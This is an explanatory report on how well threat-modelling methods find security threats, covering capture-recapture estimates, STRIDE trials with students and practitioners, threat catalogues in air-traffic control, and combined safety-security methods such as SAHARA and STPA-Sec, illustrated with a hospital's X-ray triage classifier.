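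A safety team wants an analysis that includes every real threat. The team can't check directly whether it has one, because that would require a complete list of real threats, which is what the analysis is supposed to produce. A later attack can show that the analysis missed something, but the team can't conclude that it was complete just because a year passes without an attack.

One indirect way to estimate how many threats analysts miss is to plant known flaws and see what share of them they find. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes how software testers tried this. Critics objected that planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones, so the testers would seem more thorough than they were. Flaws planted in a system design could have the same problem.

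### Estimating the total from two lists

Another indirect check is to have two teams analyse the same system separately and compare their lists. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many of the next catch are marked. Briand and colleagues recount that testers were the first in software engineering to borrow the method. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates its use in software inspections, in which people read a document or program to look for faults, to 1992.

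Suppose one team lists 20 valid threats, another lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two thirds. If it finds two thirds of any group of threats, then its own 20 are two thirds of the total, which must be 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five are still missing. If the two lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ threats and share *m*, the estimated total is:

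*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

In *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El Emam and Laitenberger (1999) derive this formula by assuming that the two people or teams find things independently. The formula also treats everything as equally easy to find.

Some real threats are harder to find than others. Suppose a system has 20 obvious threats and 20 obscure ones, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each obvious threat and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. Each team will find about 20 threats, and about 16 of them will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 24. The teams have found nearly that many between them, so they would conclude that they had missed about one threat, when they had actually missed about 16.

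A shared checklist makes this error more extreme, because threats that aren't on it will almost never appear on either team's list. If both teams use only Microsoft's threat trees, the formula estimates how many threats from the trees apply to the system. If the teams list 20 and 15 threats, with 10 in common, the estimate is 30 whether the system has no threats outside the trees or 50.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on the training data and the other on the scanner, they will find few of the same threats. With only two shared threats, the same lists would give an estimated total of 150.

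Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents whose defects they already knew, and which software professionals at NASA had searched separately. The estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four readers, and Briand and colleagues judged none of the versions accurate enough for such small groups.

El Emam and Laitenberger used simulated inspections and reached a more favourable conclusion for two readers. They were mainly interested in whether an estimate led to the right decision about reinspecting a document. In one of their examples, readers have found 20 of 30 defects, but the formula estimates a total of only 24, so they appear to have found 83% of the defects when they have found 67%. A company that requires 57% would still be right to accept the document, but one that requires 70% would accept it by mistake.

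When two teams have each analysed the whole system, a high estimate therefore justifies looking further, but a low one is only weak evidence that they can stop. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (2005) proposes a model that allows for correlation between inspectors, and it outperformed the traditional models in a numerical analysis. However, no such correction can reveal a threat that neither team could have found.

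### Students with the threat trees at hand

Scandariato and colleagues measured recall, the share of threats on a reference list that analysts found. Their three-year trial involved 57 master's students in computer science. In the first two years, ten teams of about four students analysed an online publishing system for newspapers. The system had no log-ins, encryption or activity logs, so an attacker had many options. The teams used Microsoft's 12 threat trees. They started in a four-hour lab session and had about ten days to finish at home.

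An average team reported 21.1 valid threats and 4.9 invalid ones, and missed 38.7. Precision averaged 0.81 and recall 0.36, so most of the threats the teams reported were valid, but they found only about a third of those that existed. They found 1.8 valid threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up.

Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Without the best team, average recall would have been about 0.29. The best team had drawn the smallest diagram, with seven elements, but across all ten teams diagram size did not correlate with the number of valid threats.

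Two of the researchers built the reference list from the threat trees by deciding which of the trees' template threats applied to the publishing system. They counted a threat as missed if a team gave no example of it. One example was enough, so a team that mentioned eavesdropping on one data flow got credit for eavesdropping in general. Listing every applicable threat at every element would have produced 214 threats on average, and by that stricter count the teams found about a tenth.

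A threat also had to match a template to count as valid, so the marking rules would have treated a genuine attack that wasn't in the trees as an error. The trial therefore gave no credit for finding unpublished attacks, which is the main advantage claimed for system-first analysis. It also couldn't show how many attacks outside the trees the students had missed.

The book the students were using included the threat templates, so they can't have missed threats simply because they had never heard of them. Scandariato and colleagues looked for particular threats that teams kept forgetting but found none. They thought the number of threats overwhelmed the teams. Denial of service had as many as 20 templates, and the teams missed almost three times as many threats in that category as they found. Teams that spent more hours did not find more threats.

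The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed. They rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and discussions at the final exam confirmed the impression that they were overconfident. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more valid ones, perhaps because they better understood what the task involved. A team's feeling that it has finished is therefore poor evidence that it has, yet the Dutch organisations that Verreydt and colleagues interviewed often ended their sessions when nobody could think of another threat.

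In the third year, four new teams added log-ins and access rules to the publishing system before analysing it. They drew much larger diagrams and took almost three times as long, but precision was 0.76 and recall only 0.31. Four teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and only one researcher marked their reports. Still, the low recall in the first two years doesn't seem to have been limited to a system without defences.

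### Elements or interactions

An analyst can go through the diagram one element at a time, as in the hospital example, or one interaction at a time. In the interaction version, the analyst considers an exchange such as "the scanner sends X-rays to the intake service" as a whole, which might make attacks that involve two components easier to notice. Shostack wrote that the element version is simpler for beginners, but that both versions lead to the same number of threats.

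Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested this with 110 master's students, most of whom had little security expertise. They randomly divided the students into 27 teams, assigned each team one version of STRIDE, and gave the teams four hours to analyse a home-monitoring system. In this system, sensors in the house send readings to a gateway, which passes them to an online service that the owner can check.

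Among teams of beginners, those that worked by element had an average recall of 0.62, compared with 0.49 for those that worked by interaction and so considered pairs of components. The difference was statistically significant. Precision was 0.60 in both groups. The interaction teams had more complicated instructions and tended to draw larger diagrams, either of which might explain why they missed more threats.

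*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the experiment with 45 students, who worked mostly in pairs and had about two hours. This time the interaction teams did slightly better, but the difference was not significant, and a further test did not establish that the two versions were equally good. The replication did not measure recall, so it can't confirm or contradict the main result of 2018.

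| Trial | Version | Teams | Average valid threats | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing system, first two years | Element | 10 | 21.1 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Home monitoring, 2018 | Element | 14 | 14.3 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Home monitoring, 2018 | Interaction | 13 | 11.6 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Home monitoring, 2022 | Element | 12 | 5.3 | 0.40 | Not measured |
| Home monitoring, 2022 | Interaction | 10 | 5.9 | 0.43 | Not measured |

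The low precision in 2022 partly reflects poor documentation. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as invalid if the students had matched the right category to the right element but had not explained the threat properly. One pair submitted 70 threats, of which 63 were invalid.

The recall of 0.62 in 2018 is hard to compare with the 0.36 from the publishing system because the two trials used different systems, editions of the method and reference lists. Tuma and Scandariato made a separate reference list for each team because the teams had drawn slightly different diagrams. A team that forgot to draw a component would therefore probably not have lost marks for missing the threats to it. In the X-ray example, an analyst could get full marks without noticing that the diagram lacks a flow of images to the radiologist.

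The students in the 2018 trial also concentrated on the edges of the system. They were more likely to find valid threats to data flows that crossed a trust boundary. They did worse on processes and data stores, where they reported more invalid threats. About 30% of the threats they reported were duplicates. Some teams invented threats just to fill every cell of the STRIDE table, which shows that filling the table can come at the expense of useful results.

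### Practitioners and high-priority threats

Recall counts every missed threat equally, but a team might reasonably accept missing ten minor threats if it found the one that could kill a patient. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, studied this issue with seven practitioners in the car industry. The practitioners worked in two teams to analyse a system that lets a driver or technician update a vehicle's software from a phone. After training, each team had two three-hour sessions.

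A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, which finds threats first and ranks them afterwards. The other team, three practitioners and a trainee, used a "risk-first" version called eSTRIDE. They first decided which assets mattered most and which security properties those assets needed, then followed each important asset through the diagram and considered only threats to those properties. For example, if an asset mainly had to stay secret, they looked for information disclosure and ignored denial of service.

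| Priority | Found with STRIDE | Found with eSTRIDE | Found by both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 6 |

The risk-first team found twice as many high-priority threats as the STRIDE team, including all four of that team's. The teams found almost the same number of valid threats overall. The STRIDE team also listed 15 threats that were too vague to judge, such as someone hacking the phone. The researchers excluded these, which gave both teams a precision of 1. If they had counted them as invalid, the STRIDE team's precision would have been 0.44.

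With only one team per method, the people may have mattered more than the technique. The risk-first team discussed in more detail whether each attack was feasible, while the STRIDE team finished about an hour early. Tuma and colleagues thought team dynamics might explain some of the differences in how the teams worked. A larger version of the study, *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues), covered 15 practitioners at two car-industry organisations and again found twice as many high-priority threats with eSTRIDE. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results.

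The 2019 study had no reference list of threats, so recall cannot be calculated, but the total number of threats can be estimated from the overlap between the two teams. One team found 12 threats and the other found 13, with six in common. Multiplying 12 by 13 and dividing by six gives an estimated total of 26. The teams found 19 between them, so they would have missed about seven, and each team would have found roughly half. The estimate is fragile because the numbers are small. One more shared threat would lower the total to about 22.

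For high-priority threats, the estimate is 4 × 8 / 4 = 8, exactly the number the teams found, which would suggest that they missed none. But both teams used a form of STRIDE and read the same documents, so they could both have missed a serious threat that neither STRIDE nor the documents brought to mind, and the estimate would be the same. For medium-priority threats, the formula gives no estimate, because the teams found none in common and it would mean dividing by zero.

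### Threats ruled out by assumption

Analysts also leave out threats on purpose, because they assume that something makes the attack impossible or unimportant. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 written assumptions in 96 threat models of the same online service, which delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Students made 91 of the models and experts made the other five.

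The students and experts used assumptions mainly to exclude threats. One assumption, that the company stored its encryption keys safely, removed every threat that depended on someone stealing a key. Excluding threats was the purpose of 58% of the students' assumptions and 74% of the experts', although the experts' figure rests on only 38 assumptions. Most of the rest explained why a threat did apply or how urgent it was.

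An analyst has to exclude some threats to keep the list manageable, but the assumption behind an exclusion may be wrong or may stop being true later. About 40% of the assumptions relied on a security measure, and 70% of the students' assumptions stated a condition without explaining which threats it affected. For example, if a company later moved its keys to a less secure server, a colleague reading the list might not realise which threats to reconsider.

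Van Landuyt and Joosen kept invalid assumptions in their data to see how people used them, so they can't say how many real threats the analysts wrongly excluded. Recall in the publishing-system trial doesn't show this either, because the researchers adjusted the reference list to each team's assumptions. When one team assumed that the data store had unlimited capacity, fewer denial-of-service threats counted as applicable, even though an attacker could still fill the disk in a real system.

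### Applying the results to machine learning

None of these trials involved a machine-learning system, so the hospital can't assume its analysts would find 36% or 62% of the threats to its classifier. The threat trees come from conventional software, so the hospital would need to add attacks such as perturbation and membership inference to its reference list. If 60 threats in the trees applied to the hospital and its analysts found 36% of them, that would be about 22. If they then missed ten further attacks on the model, recall would fall only to 31%, although those ten might include the most dangerous threats.

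Analysts working on a machine-learning system would probably also have difficulty getting through a long list. The students had difficulty even with the threats in writing, and a machine-learning system has additional assets to consider. The hospital should also allow for wide variation in working speed. Average rates in the student trials ranged from 0.5 valid threats per hour to more than four, so a team could take from seven to 60 hours to find 30.

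The students in the 2018 trial focused on the edges of a system and did worse inside its trust boundaries, which is a particular concern for machine learning. The hospital's training set and model store both lie inside its trust boundaries. The students would probably have looked closely at the supplier's deliveries and less carefully at who could replace the weights. A hospital could compensate by starting its session with those two stores, while people are still fresh.

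The risk-first result may carry over too, provided the team knows how an attacker could affect each important asset. If the hospital ranked the correctness of the urgency label highest, its analysts could trace that label back through the inference service to the weights and the training data, and would have a good chance of finding label tampering. They might still miss a perturbation too small for a radiologist to see, because they can rank an asset highly without knowing how the model can fail.

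People outside machine learning may find assumptions about it harder to judge. A security engineer can usually tell whether a connection is encrypted, but may accept that "the supplier checks its labels" or that "small changes to an image don't matter" without knowing how to test either claim. Accepting the first would remove most data-poisoning threats from the hospital's list, and accepting the second would remove perturbation. A data scientist should therefore review any threats excluded on the basis of such claims.

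## Whether catalogues improve an analysis

The student trials of STRIDE showed that people given a list do not necessarily use it well. Testing whether a catalogue helps at all requires comparing people who have one with people who don't. Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in air-traffic control in *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis*. They interviewed 20 practitioners and ran experiments with 18 students and 15 professionals. The data come from 2013 and 2014, years before ATLAS existed, and do not concern machine learning.

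### When experts and novices open the catalogue

The 20 practitioners handled security analysis for SESAR, a European research programme on air-traffic management. On average they had 17.5 years of work experience and seven years in risk assessment. They met in four groups of five, and each group met for about half an hour.

The more senior experts typically saw a catalogue as a check on their own ideas. One wanted to open it after brainstorming, to verify that the group had identified all the controls (the measures that protect a system). Another agreed that it looked more useful "in retrospect, to check what you thought." But one participant wanted a comprehensive threat catalogue that people could start from and add to later.

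Labunets and colleagues concluded that experts mainly use catalogues to check their work and share a vocabulary, while novices use them to find threats. A novice at security assessment may have decades of experience in their own field. Several SESAR safety experts, for example, might never have assessed security. At the hospital, the radiologist and probably the safety team would also count as novices.

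There is little evidence about when to consult the catalogue. Labunets's (2016) doctoral thesis, *Security Risk Assessment Methods*, covers the same interviews and counts how often each topic came up. Only five of the 248 coded remarks were about catalogues, and one group never mentioned them. The practitioners talked far more about clear steps, practical guidelines and agreed terminology.

Students in a separate experiment in the thesis were much keener on threat catalogues than the practitioners were. After trying two risk assessment methods, they made 59 favourable remarks about catalogues, more than about any other topic. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because the students' questionnaire asked about catalogues and the practitioners' discussion guide did not. Still, the difference fits the idea that novices rely on catalogues more.

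*Check, Check, Check, We Got Those*, an interview study by Bergström, Lundgren and colleagues (2023), also discusses how detailed a catalogue should be and how the level of detail affects novices. Labunets and colleagues could test the effect of size directly because they gave people catalogues of very different lengths.

### The control-tower experiments

Participants analysed a remotely operated control tower. Its controllers watch the airport from elsewhere through cameras and other sensors. An attacker could tamper with the sensor data or damage the cameras at the airport.

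All participants used SecRAM, a risk-assessment method for air-traffic management, and had two days for the work. An analyst using SecRAM identifies the assets, then the threats to them, then suitable controls. The researchers had already done the first step and gave them the asset analysis.

| | Specialised catalogue | General catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation | BSI, Germany's federal office for information security |
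| Threats | 32 | 621 |
| Controls | 51 | 1,444 |
| Length | 155 pages | About 2,500 pages |

Independent experts from the industry rated the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). They gave a 2 if the threats were not specific to the control tower, a 3 if some were related to it, a 4 if they were specific to it, and a 5 only if they were significant for it. Labunets and colleagues did not score people on the number of threats, because anyone can copy entries from a catalogue whether or not they apply.

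### Students with a short or a long catalogue

The 18 master's students knew nothing about air-traffic management and worked in pairs. Five teams had the specialised catalogue and four had the general one. Teams with the specialised catalogue averaged slightly higher on threats (3.33 against 3.08) and slightly lower on controls (3.27 against 3.58). Neither difference was statistically significant.

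This does not prove that the catalogues were equally good. Labunets and colleagues therefore tested whether any real difference was smaller than 0.7 points. The results just missed the usual 0.05 significance threshold, with p = 0.06 for threats and 0.09 for controls.

The thesis also gives the number of threats each team listed. Teams with the general catalogue listed 32 on average, and teams with the specialised one listed 29.6. The general catalogue has nearly 20 times as many threats, but its teams' lists were only 8% longer. One team with the specialised catalogue listed 53 threats, more than the catalogue's 32 entries, presumably because the same entry can apply to several assets.

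The students rated the specialised catalogue as more useful (3.64 against 3.07 out of 5, p = 0.02), although it did not clearly improve their work. Staff preference alone is therefore not a good reason for a hospital to choose a catalogue. *Which security catalogue is better for novices?* (2016), an earlier paper on this experiment, reports that the students also found the specialised catalogue easier to use, but in the 2023 analysis the two catalogues scored almost the same for ease of use.

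The professionals' comments help explain why a long catalogue may add little. One person who had no catalogue watched colleagues get lost in the general catalogue and keep returning to the same two or three items. Another, who used the specialised catalogue, read only the titles and found that enough.

### Professionals with and without a catalogue

The 15 professionals came from Italian air-traffic companies, and each worked alone. Five had the specialised catalogue, five had the general one and five had no catalogue. Labunets and colleagues then grouped them by whether they had security expertise.

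| Group | People | Average rating, threats | Average rating, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security experts with a catalogue | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| Security experts without a catalogue | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Others with a catalogue | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The best evidence that catalogues help comes from security experts, who might seem to need them least. They did better with a catalogue than without one, both on threats (p = 0.02) and on controls (p = 0.03). If catalogues made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one for threats would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

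The comparison between non-experts with a catalogue and experts without one is less clear. De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues reported in *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (2015) that the two groups identified threats and controls of the same quality. In 2023, Labunets and colleagues called the same comparison inconclusive because they could show neither a difference between the groups nor equivalence. The later reading is right, because with six people in one group and five in the other, a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

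Even equal scores would not have been very reassuring, because the experts without a catalogue averaged less than 3. Someone with the specialised catalogue produced the best analysis, and one assessor praised it as the only one to mention loss of separation, which is when aircraft come too close to each other. Preventing this is a basic purpose of air-traffic control. If the assessor was right, 14 professionals left it out, including nine who had a catalogue.

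### How fragile the result is

The result for security experts depends on who is counted as one. The analysis includes four catalogue users and five non-users as experts, but a table in the thesis lists only three catalogue users and four non-users as having security knowledge. Only one set of four catalogue users matches the published averages, and the table lists two of those four as having no security knowledge.

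The table may be wrong. If it is right, the average ratings for threats become 4.0 for security experts with a catalogue and 2.9 for those without. The gap is nearly as wide as before, but with groups of only three and four people, a standard rank test cannot find it significant at the 0.05 level. Even if every expert with a catalogue had scored higher than every expert without one, p would have been 2/35, or about 0.057, because two of the 35 ways to split seven people into groups of these sizes separate the high scorers completely from the low scorers. The table's labels would also raise the average for non-experts with a catalogue from 2.5 to 2.8, almost the same as for experts without one.

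Grouping the professionals by catalogue avoids the question of who was an expert. The averages below come from the individual results in the thesis.

| Catalogue | People | Average number of threats | Average rating, threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| General | 5 | 14.2 | 2.7 |
| Specialised | 5 | 18.6 | 3.6 |

On these figures, people with the general catalogue did no better than people with no catalogue, and any benefit came from the specialised one. But ratings in the specialised group ranged from 2 to 5, and without its best analyst the average would drop to 3.25. These results justify further tests of short, specialised catalogues but don't prove that they work.

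The groups also differed in experience. People without a catalogue had worked for 13.8 years on average, compared with 5.0 years for those with one. Longer experience should have helped the people without a catalogue, so it probably doesn't explain their lower scores.

The ratings were subjective. The three assessors agreed moderately on the students' work, at about 0.45 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. One professional who worked without a catalogue received a 2 for threats from one assessor and a 4 from the other.

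### Adding a catalogue or replacing the analysis

An analyst could earn a 4 for a list of specific threats and still miss the most dangerous one. The assessors rated the threats participants wrote down without a reference list of those they should have found, so the scores can't be compared with the recall of students using STRIDE. Part of a catalogue's effect on the scores may have come from better wording. Participants valued it as a source of common terms, and assessors from the same industry would probably recognise and favour those terms.

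All participants began with a finished asset analysis, which listed what needed protecting. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding a catalogue to that analysis. Nobody worked from a catalogue alone, so the results can't show that a catalogue could replace an asset analysis.

The experiment also did not compare a catalogue with STRIDE. The professionals without a catalogue had SecRAM's steps and the asset list, but not STRIDE's six categories or its threat trees to prompt them. A STRIDE analyst at the hospital would have more help, and might gain less from a catalogue.

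The experts' advice to brainstorm first is also untested. Participants received their catalogues at the start, and no group had to finish its own list before opening one. A hospital can reasonably follow the advice, but it would be relying on the judgement of experienced people rather than on experimental evidence.

Research on other kinds of catalogue gives some support for combining the approaches, though written expertise evidently doesn't help with every task. Labunets cites an experiment on identifying non-functional requirements (qualities a program should have, such as speed or reliability). People who used a catalogue together with a systematic method identified them significantly better than people who used only one. But Labunets also cites a study of security patterns (ready-made solutions to common design problems) that did not show they made designs more secure.

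### No comparable trial for machine learning

No published trial appears to have compared teams that use ATLAS or an OWASP list to analyse a machine-learning system with similar teams that use neither. The trial of ThreatFinderAI came closest, but it had no group working without the tool.

A catalogue could well help more with machine learning than it did with the control tower. One entry in the air-traffic catalogue is social engineering, or tricking people into giving access. Most security experts would think of that unaided, but far fewer would think of membership inference.

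The hospital's security engineer may also find it harder to judge whether a catalogue entry applies. Professionals without security expertise averaged 2.5 for threats even with a catalogue, which on the assessors' scale means much of what they wrote was not specific to the tower. The engineer could make the same mistake by copying down "data poisoning" without noticing that the supplier provides the labels.

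Labunets and colleagues did not study security experts who were new to the field being analysed, because their interviews had convinced them that such experts could not make usable recommendations without help from someone who knew it. Security experts may usually be new to machine learning, so the hospital would do better to have its engineer and data scientist read the catalogue together.

The apparent advantage of a specialised catalogue may not carry over to ATLAS. EUROCONTROL's catalogue specialises in a line of work and describes threats in terms that air-traffic staff use, whereas ATLAS specialises in a technology. The hospital can learn from ATLAS how someone might fool an image classifier, but not which mistakes would harm a patient waiting for an X-ray result.

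Catalogues become outdated even in air-traffic management, where the technology changes more slowly than in machine learning. *Air Traffic Management Security in the Digital Age*, which proposes an improved version of SecRAM, attributes overlooked vulnerabilities partly to outdated lists.

Labunets and colleagues suggest that people who know the field could use a searchable catalogue to draft an analysis, which security experts would then check. They did not test this arrangement, but it would suit a hospital that can afford a security specialist for only a day or two.

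A direct test of the two approaches would need at least three groups working on the same machine-learning system. One would use a diagram and STRIDE, another a catalogue and a short description of the system, and the third would use both. The test would also have to include some real threats that are not in the catalogue, because otherwise the groups using it would already have a list of every threat they were meant to find.

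## Which list of threats serves hazard identification better

The STRIDE trials counted valid threats, and the air-traffic assessors rated how specific the threats were. A safety engineer also needs enough detail to connect each threat to a dangerous state. "Tampering with flow 1" and "adversarial perturbation" are both valid threats to the hospital's classifier, but the engineer can't tell from either phrase what could happen to a patient.

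### What a usable threat record contains

A hazard analyst needs to know where an attack enters the system, what the attacker must have to carry it out, which function fails as a result, how it fails, and in what circumstances that failure hurts someone. STRIDE and catalogue lookup each supply part of this information.

| | STRIDE | Catalogue lookup | What the team must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attack enters | An element or flow in the diagram | Usually a type of asset | After a lookup, the place in this system |
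| What the attacker needs | Some of it, from threat trees and written assumptions | Often, in general terms | Who has that access here |
| Which function goes wrong, and how | A violated security property | How the model misbehaves | What people use the function for |
| When that harms someone | No | No | All of it |

STRIDE describes the failure too abstractly for a safety engineer. A loss of integrity in the image archive could mean a file that nobody can open or an X-ray stored under the wrong patient's name, and these have very different consequences. Catalogue entries describe more concretely how a model fails, but their writers can't know whether the model is used to organise holiday photos or to sort patients.

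*SaSeVAL* (2021) is a method for checking that attacks cannot violate a system's safety goals. The analyst considers eight ways each function could go wrong: no, unintended, too early, too late, less, more, inverted and intermittent. The analyst then describes each attack in ordinary language and links it to a safety goal, without writing any attack code.

A full record for the junk-image attack on the hospital's archive might read:

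- Entry: the scanner's connection to the intake service
- Requirements: access to that connection, but no knowledge of machine learning
- Failure: the classifier gives new X-rays no urgency label, or gives it too late
- Harm: a patient with a collapsed lung is waiting, and the radiologist has no other sign that the case is urgent

The security engineer could write the first two lines but needs a clinician's help with the last, because the harm depends on what staff do when the ranking stops. If they read X-rays in order of arrival, the patient waits no longer than before the hospital had a classifier, but if they leave unranked X-rays until the end of the day, the attack could kill someone.

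Carmakers have a similar need. Their security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, is based on threat analysis and risk assessment but doesn't prescribe a method. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) proposes combining STRIDE with CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, to identify threat scenarios, attack paths and the resulting damage. The combination could supply much of the record, but someone who knows the car would still have to judge when the damage becomes dangerous.

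### Three hazards for the X-ray classifier

The hospital can list its hazards before it has any list of threats. The classifier's function is to rank incoming X-rays by urgency, and the eight failure words suggest three hazards:

- An urgent finding gets a low rank ("less").
- Results are missing or delayed ("no" and "too late").
- So many routine X-rays get a high rank that false alarms flood the worklist ("more").

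The other words add little here. "Inverted" combines the first and third hazards, and "too early" doesn't suggest anything dangerous. But "intermittent" is a useful reminder that the ranking could usually be right and go wrong only for images with a trigger mark, which is how a backdoor behaves.

Leveson and Thomas might merge the three, because in each case an urgent X-ray waits too long. But it helps to keep them separate, because they differ in how easily staff would notice them. Staff would see a missing label immediately and would probably notice a flood of alarms within a few hours, though they couldn't tell which alarms were real. Nothing would alert them to a low rank on a single urgent X-ray.

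In Microsoft's 2019 guidance, Marshall and colleagues tell reviewers to ask what a false positive looks like in their product and what effect a false negative would have. Asking this could have revealed two of these hazards.

The hazard list is also useful for checking countermeasures. Marshall and colleagues recommend limiting the number of alerts from any one source to prevent a flood of false alarms. In the X-ray example, every new image comes from the same scanner, so the limit would reduce false alarms but also delay alerts about real emergencies.

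### SAHARA: forwarding threats to the safety team

*SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) combines STRIDE with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the procedure carmakers follow under the safety standard ISO 26262. Macher, Höller and colleagues describe the method more fully in a chapter of *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security* (Koornneef and van Gulijk, 2015).

In its usual analysis, the safety team describes each hazard and the worst situation in which it could occur. It then rates how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. From these ratings it sets a safety goal, such as preventing a battery from overheating.

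Security specialists separately use STRIDE to list possible attacks on each component. For each attack, they add the situation in which it might happen and the malfunction it would cause. These additions bring a STRIDE threat much closer to the record a hazard analyst needs.

The specialists then give each threat three ratings. *R* is for the resources an attacker needs, from 0 for nothing beyond everyday objects to 3 for advanced tools such as debuggers. *K* is for know-how, from 0 for none to 2 for detailed knowledge of the system's internals. *T* is for how serious the threat is, from 0 for no effect on security to 3 for possible danger to life. They combine the ratings as follows:

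*S* = 5 − *K* − *R* + *T*

The threat's security level is 4 if *S* is 7 or more, 3 if it is 6, 2 if it is 5, 1 if it is 4, and otherwise 0. However, whatever *S* is, a threat with *T* = 0 gets level 0, and a threat with *T* = 3 gets at least level 1, so a possible danger to life does not get level 0 just because the attack is difficult.

The hospital might rate four of its threats like this:

| Threat | *R* | *K* | *T* | *S* | Security level | Forwarded to the safety team |
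|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone at the supplier mislabels images | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| Junk images fill the archive | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| A small change to an X-ray makes an urgent case look routine | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Membership inference | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |

Only *T* determines whether the safety team sees a threat. The perturbation attack in the third row is difficult and has a low security level, but the specialists still forward it. The safety team then rates it for severity, exposure and controllability like any other hazard.

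This filter depends on security specialists recognising danger to a patient, which they may not be able to do. The examples that Macher, Höller and colleagues give for the scale could even mislead them. "Annoying manipulation" is an example of *T* = 1, and an unavailable service is an example of *T* = 2. A specialist who followed these examples could give a flood of false alarms a 1 and a full archive a 2. The safety team would then hear about neither attack, although each leads to one of the hospital's three hazards. A radiologist should therefore help with the *T* ratings.

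The scale is also unclear about membership inference. The ratings table lists possible privacy intrusion under level 2, but the accompanying text includes privacy intrusion in level 3. If the specialists followed the text, they would forward membership inference to a safety team that could do nothing with it. This would waste some time, but failing to forward a dangerous threat would be much worse.

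Macher, Höller and colleagues preferred to rate the resources and know-how an attack requires rather than estimate its likelihood, partly because they expected those ratings to change less over a product's life. This is reasonable when the tools are screwdrivers and oscilloscopes. But if someone published a program that creates perturbations for attacking machine-learning systems, both ratings would drop as soon as others could download it.

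### The 34% gain in hazardous situations

Macher, Höller and colleagues applied SAHARA to the control system of a high-voltage car battery. They analysed 52 hazardous situations and used STRIDE to identify 37 security threats, 18 of which might affect safety goals. They report that SAHARA identified 34% more hazardous situations than a traditional HARA.

The figure seems to come from dividing 18 by 52, which gives 34.6%. If so, it includes every forwarded threat as an additional hazardous situation. But a carmaker sets safety goals for hazards it already knows about, so a threat to a safety goal may only be a new cause of a known hazard. Macher, Höller and colleagues call the additions new hazards, but they don't distinguish new dangerous states from new causes of known ones.

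Still, the people who designed the method judged nearly half of the STRIDE threats relevant to safety. The battery system was a simplified training example, and they did not claim that the analysis was complete. No second team looked for attacks in another way, so we can't tell from the 34% whether STRIDE was better than a catalogue for this purpose.

Several related methods can only add causes to failures that were identified before anyone considered attackers. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) compares seven methods that combine safety and security analysis, including SAHARA. Three of them begin with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a failure to the events that could cause it. The analyst then attaches a tree of attack steps to any event that an attacker could also bring about.

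This may be less of a limitation than it seems. Chockalingam and colleagues mention a cyber-attack in Łódź that derailed four trams and injured 12 people. Any tram operator would already have listed derailment as a hazard, but the operator might not have known that an outsider could cause one.

### STPA-Sec: starting from losses

In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) question whether security analysis should concentrate on threats. Their method, STPA-Sec, extends the hazard-analysis method in the *STPA Handbook* to deliberate attacks. It shifts attention from the threat that triggers a loss to the wider system that allows the loss.

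The team first decides which losses it can't accept, such as a patient dying because treatment came too late. It then identifies the states of the system that could lead to those losses. Next it draws a control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback they receive. For each command, known as a control action, the team considers four ways it could be unsafe:

- Nobody gives it when it is needed.
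- Somebody gives it when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or continues too long.

Only then does the team work out how each unsafe action could come about, and this is where attackers enter the analysis.

In the X-ray example, the radiologist is a controller, reading a particular X-ray is a control action, and the urgency label is feedback. The radiologist might never read an urgent X-ray, read it too late, or read routine ones first. These possibilities match the three hazards fairly closely. A less obvious possibility is "stops too soon", where a radiologist who sees the label "routine" might look at the image for only a few seconds. A low rank could therefore harm a patient even when nobody has to wait.

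None of the 60 STRIDE pairings or the catalogue entries would lead an analyst to consider the radiologist's attention. STPA-Sec would, because the radiologist is part of the control structure and the analyst has to consider what the radiologist does with the label.

Starting from losses has other advantages. The hospital knows which outcomes it can't accept, but little about who might attack it or how. A short list of losses is easier to review than a long list of attacks. One defence may also work against several causes. If the hospital compared the classifier's rankings with the radiologists' findings every week, it could notice a drop in accuracy whether the cause was mislabelled images, replaced weights or a mistake in training.

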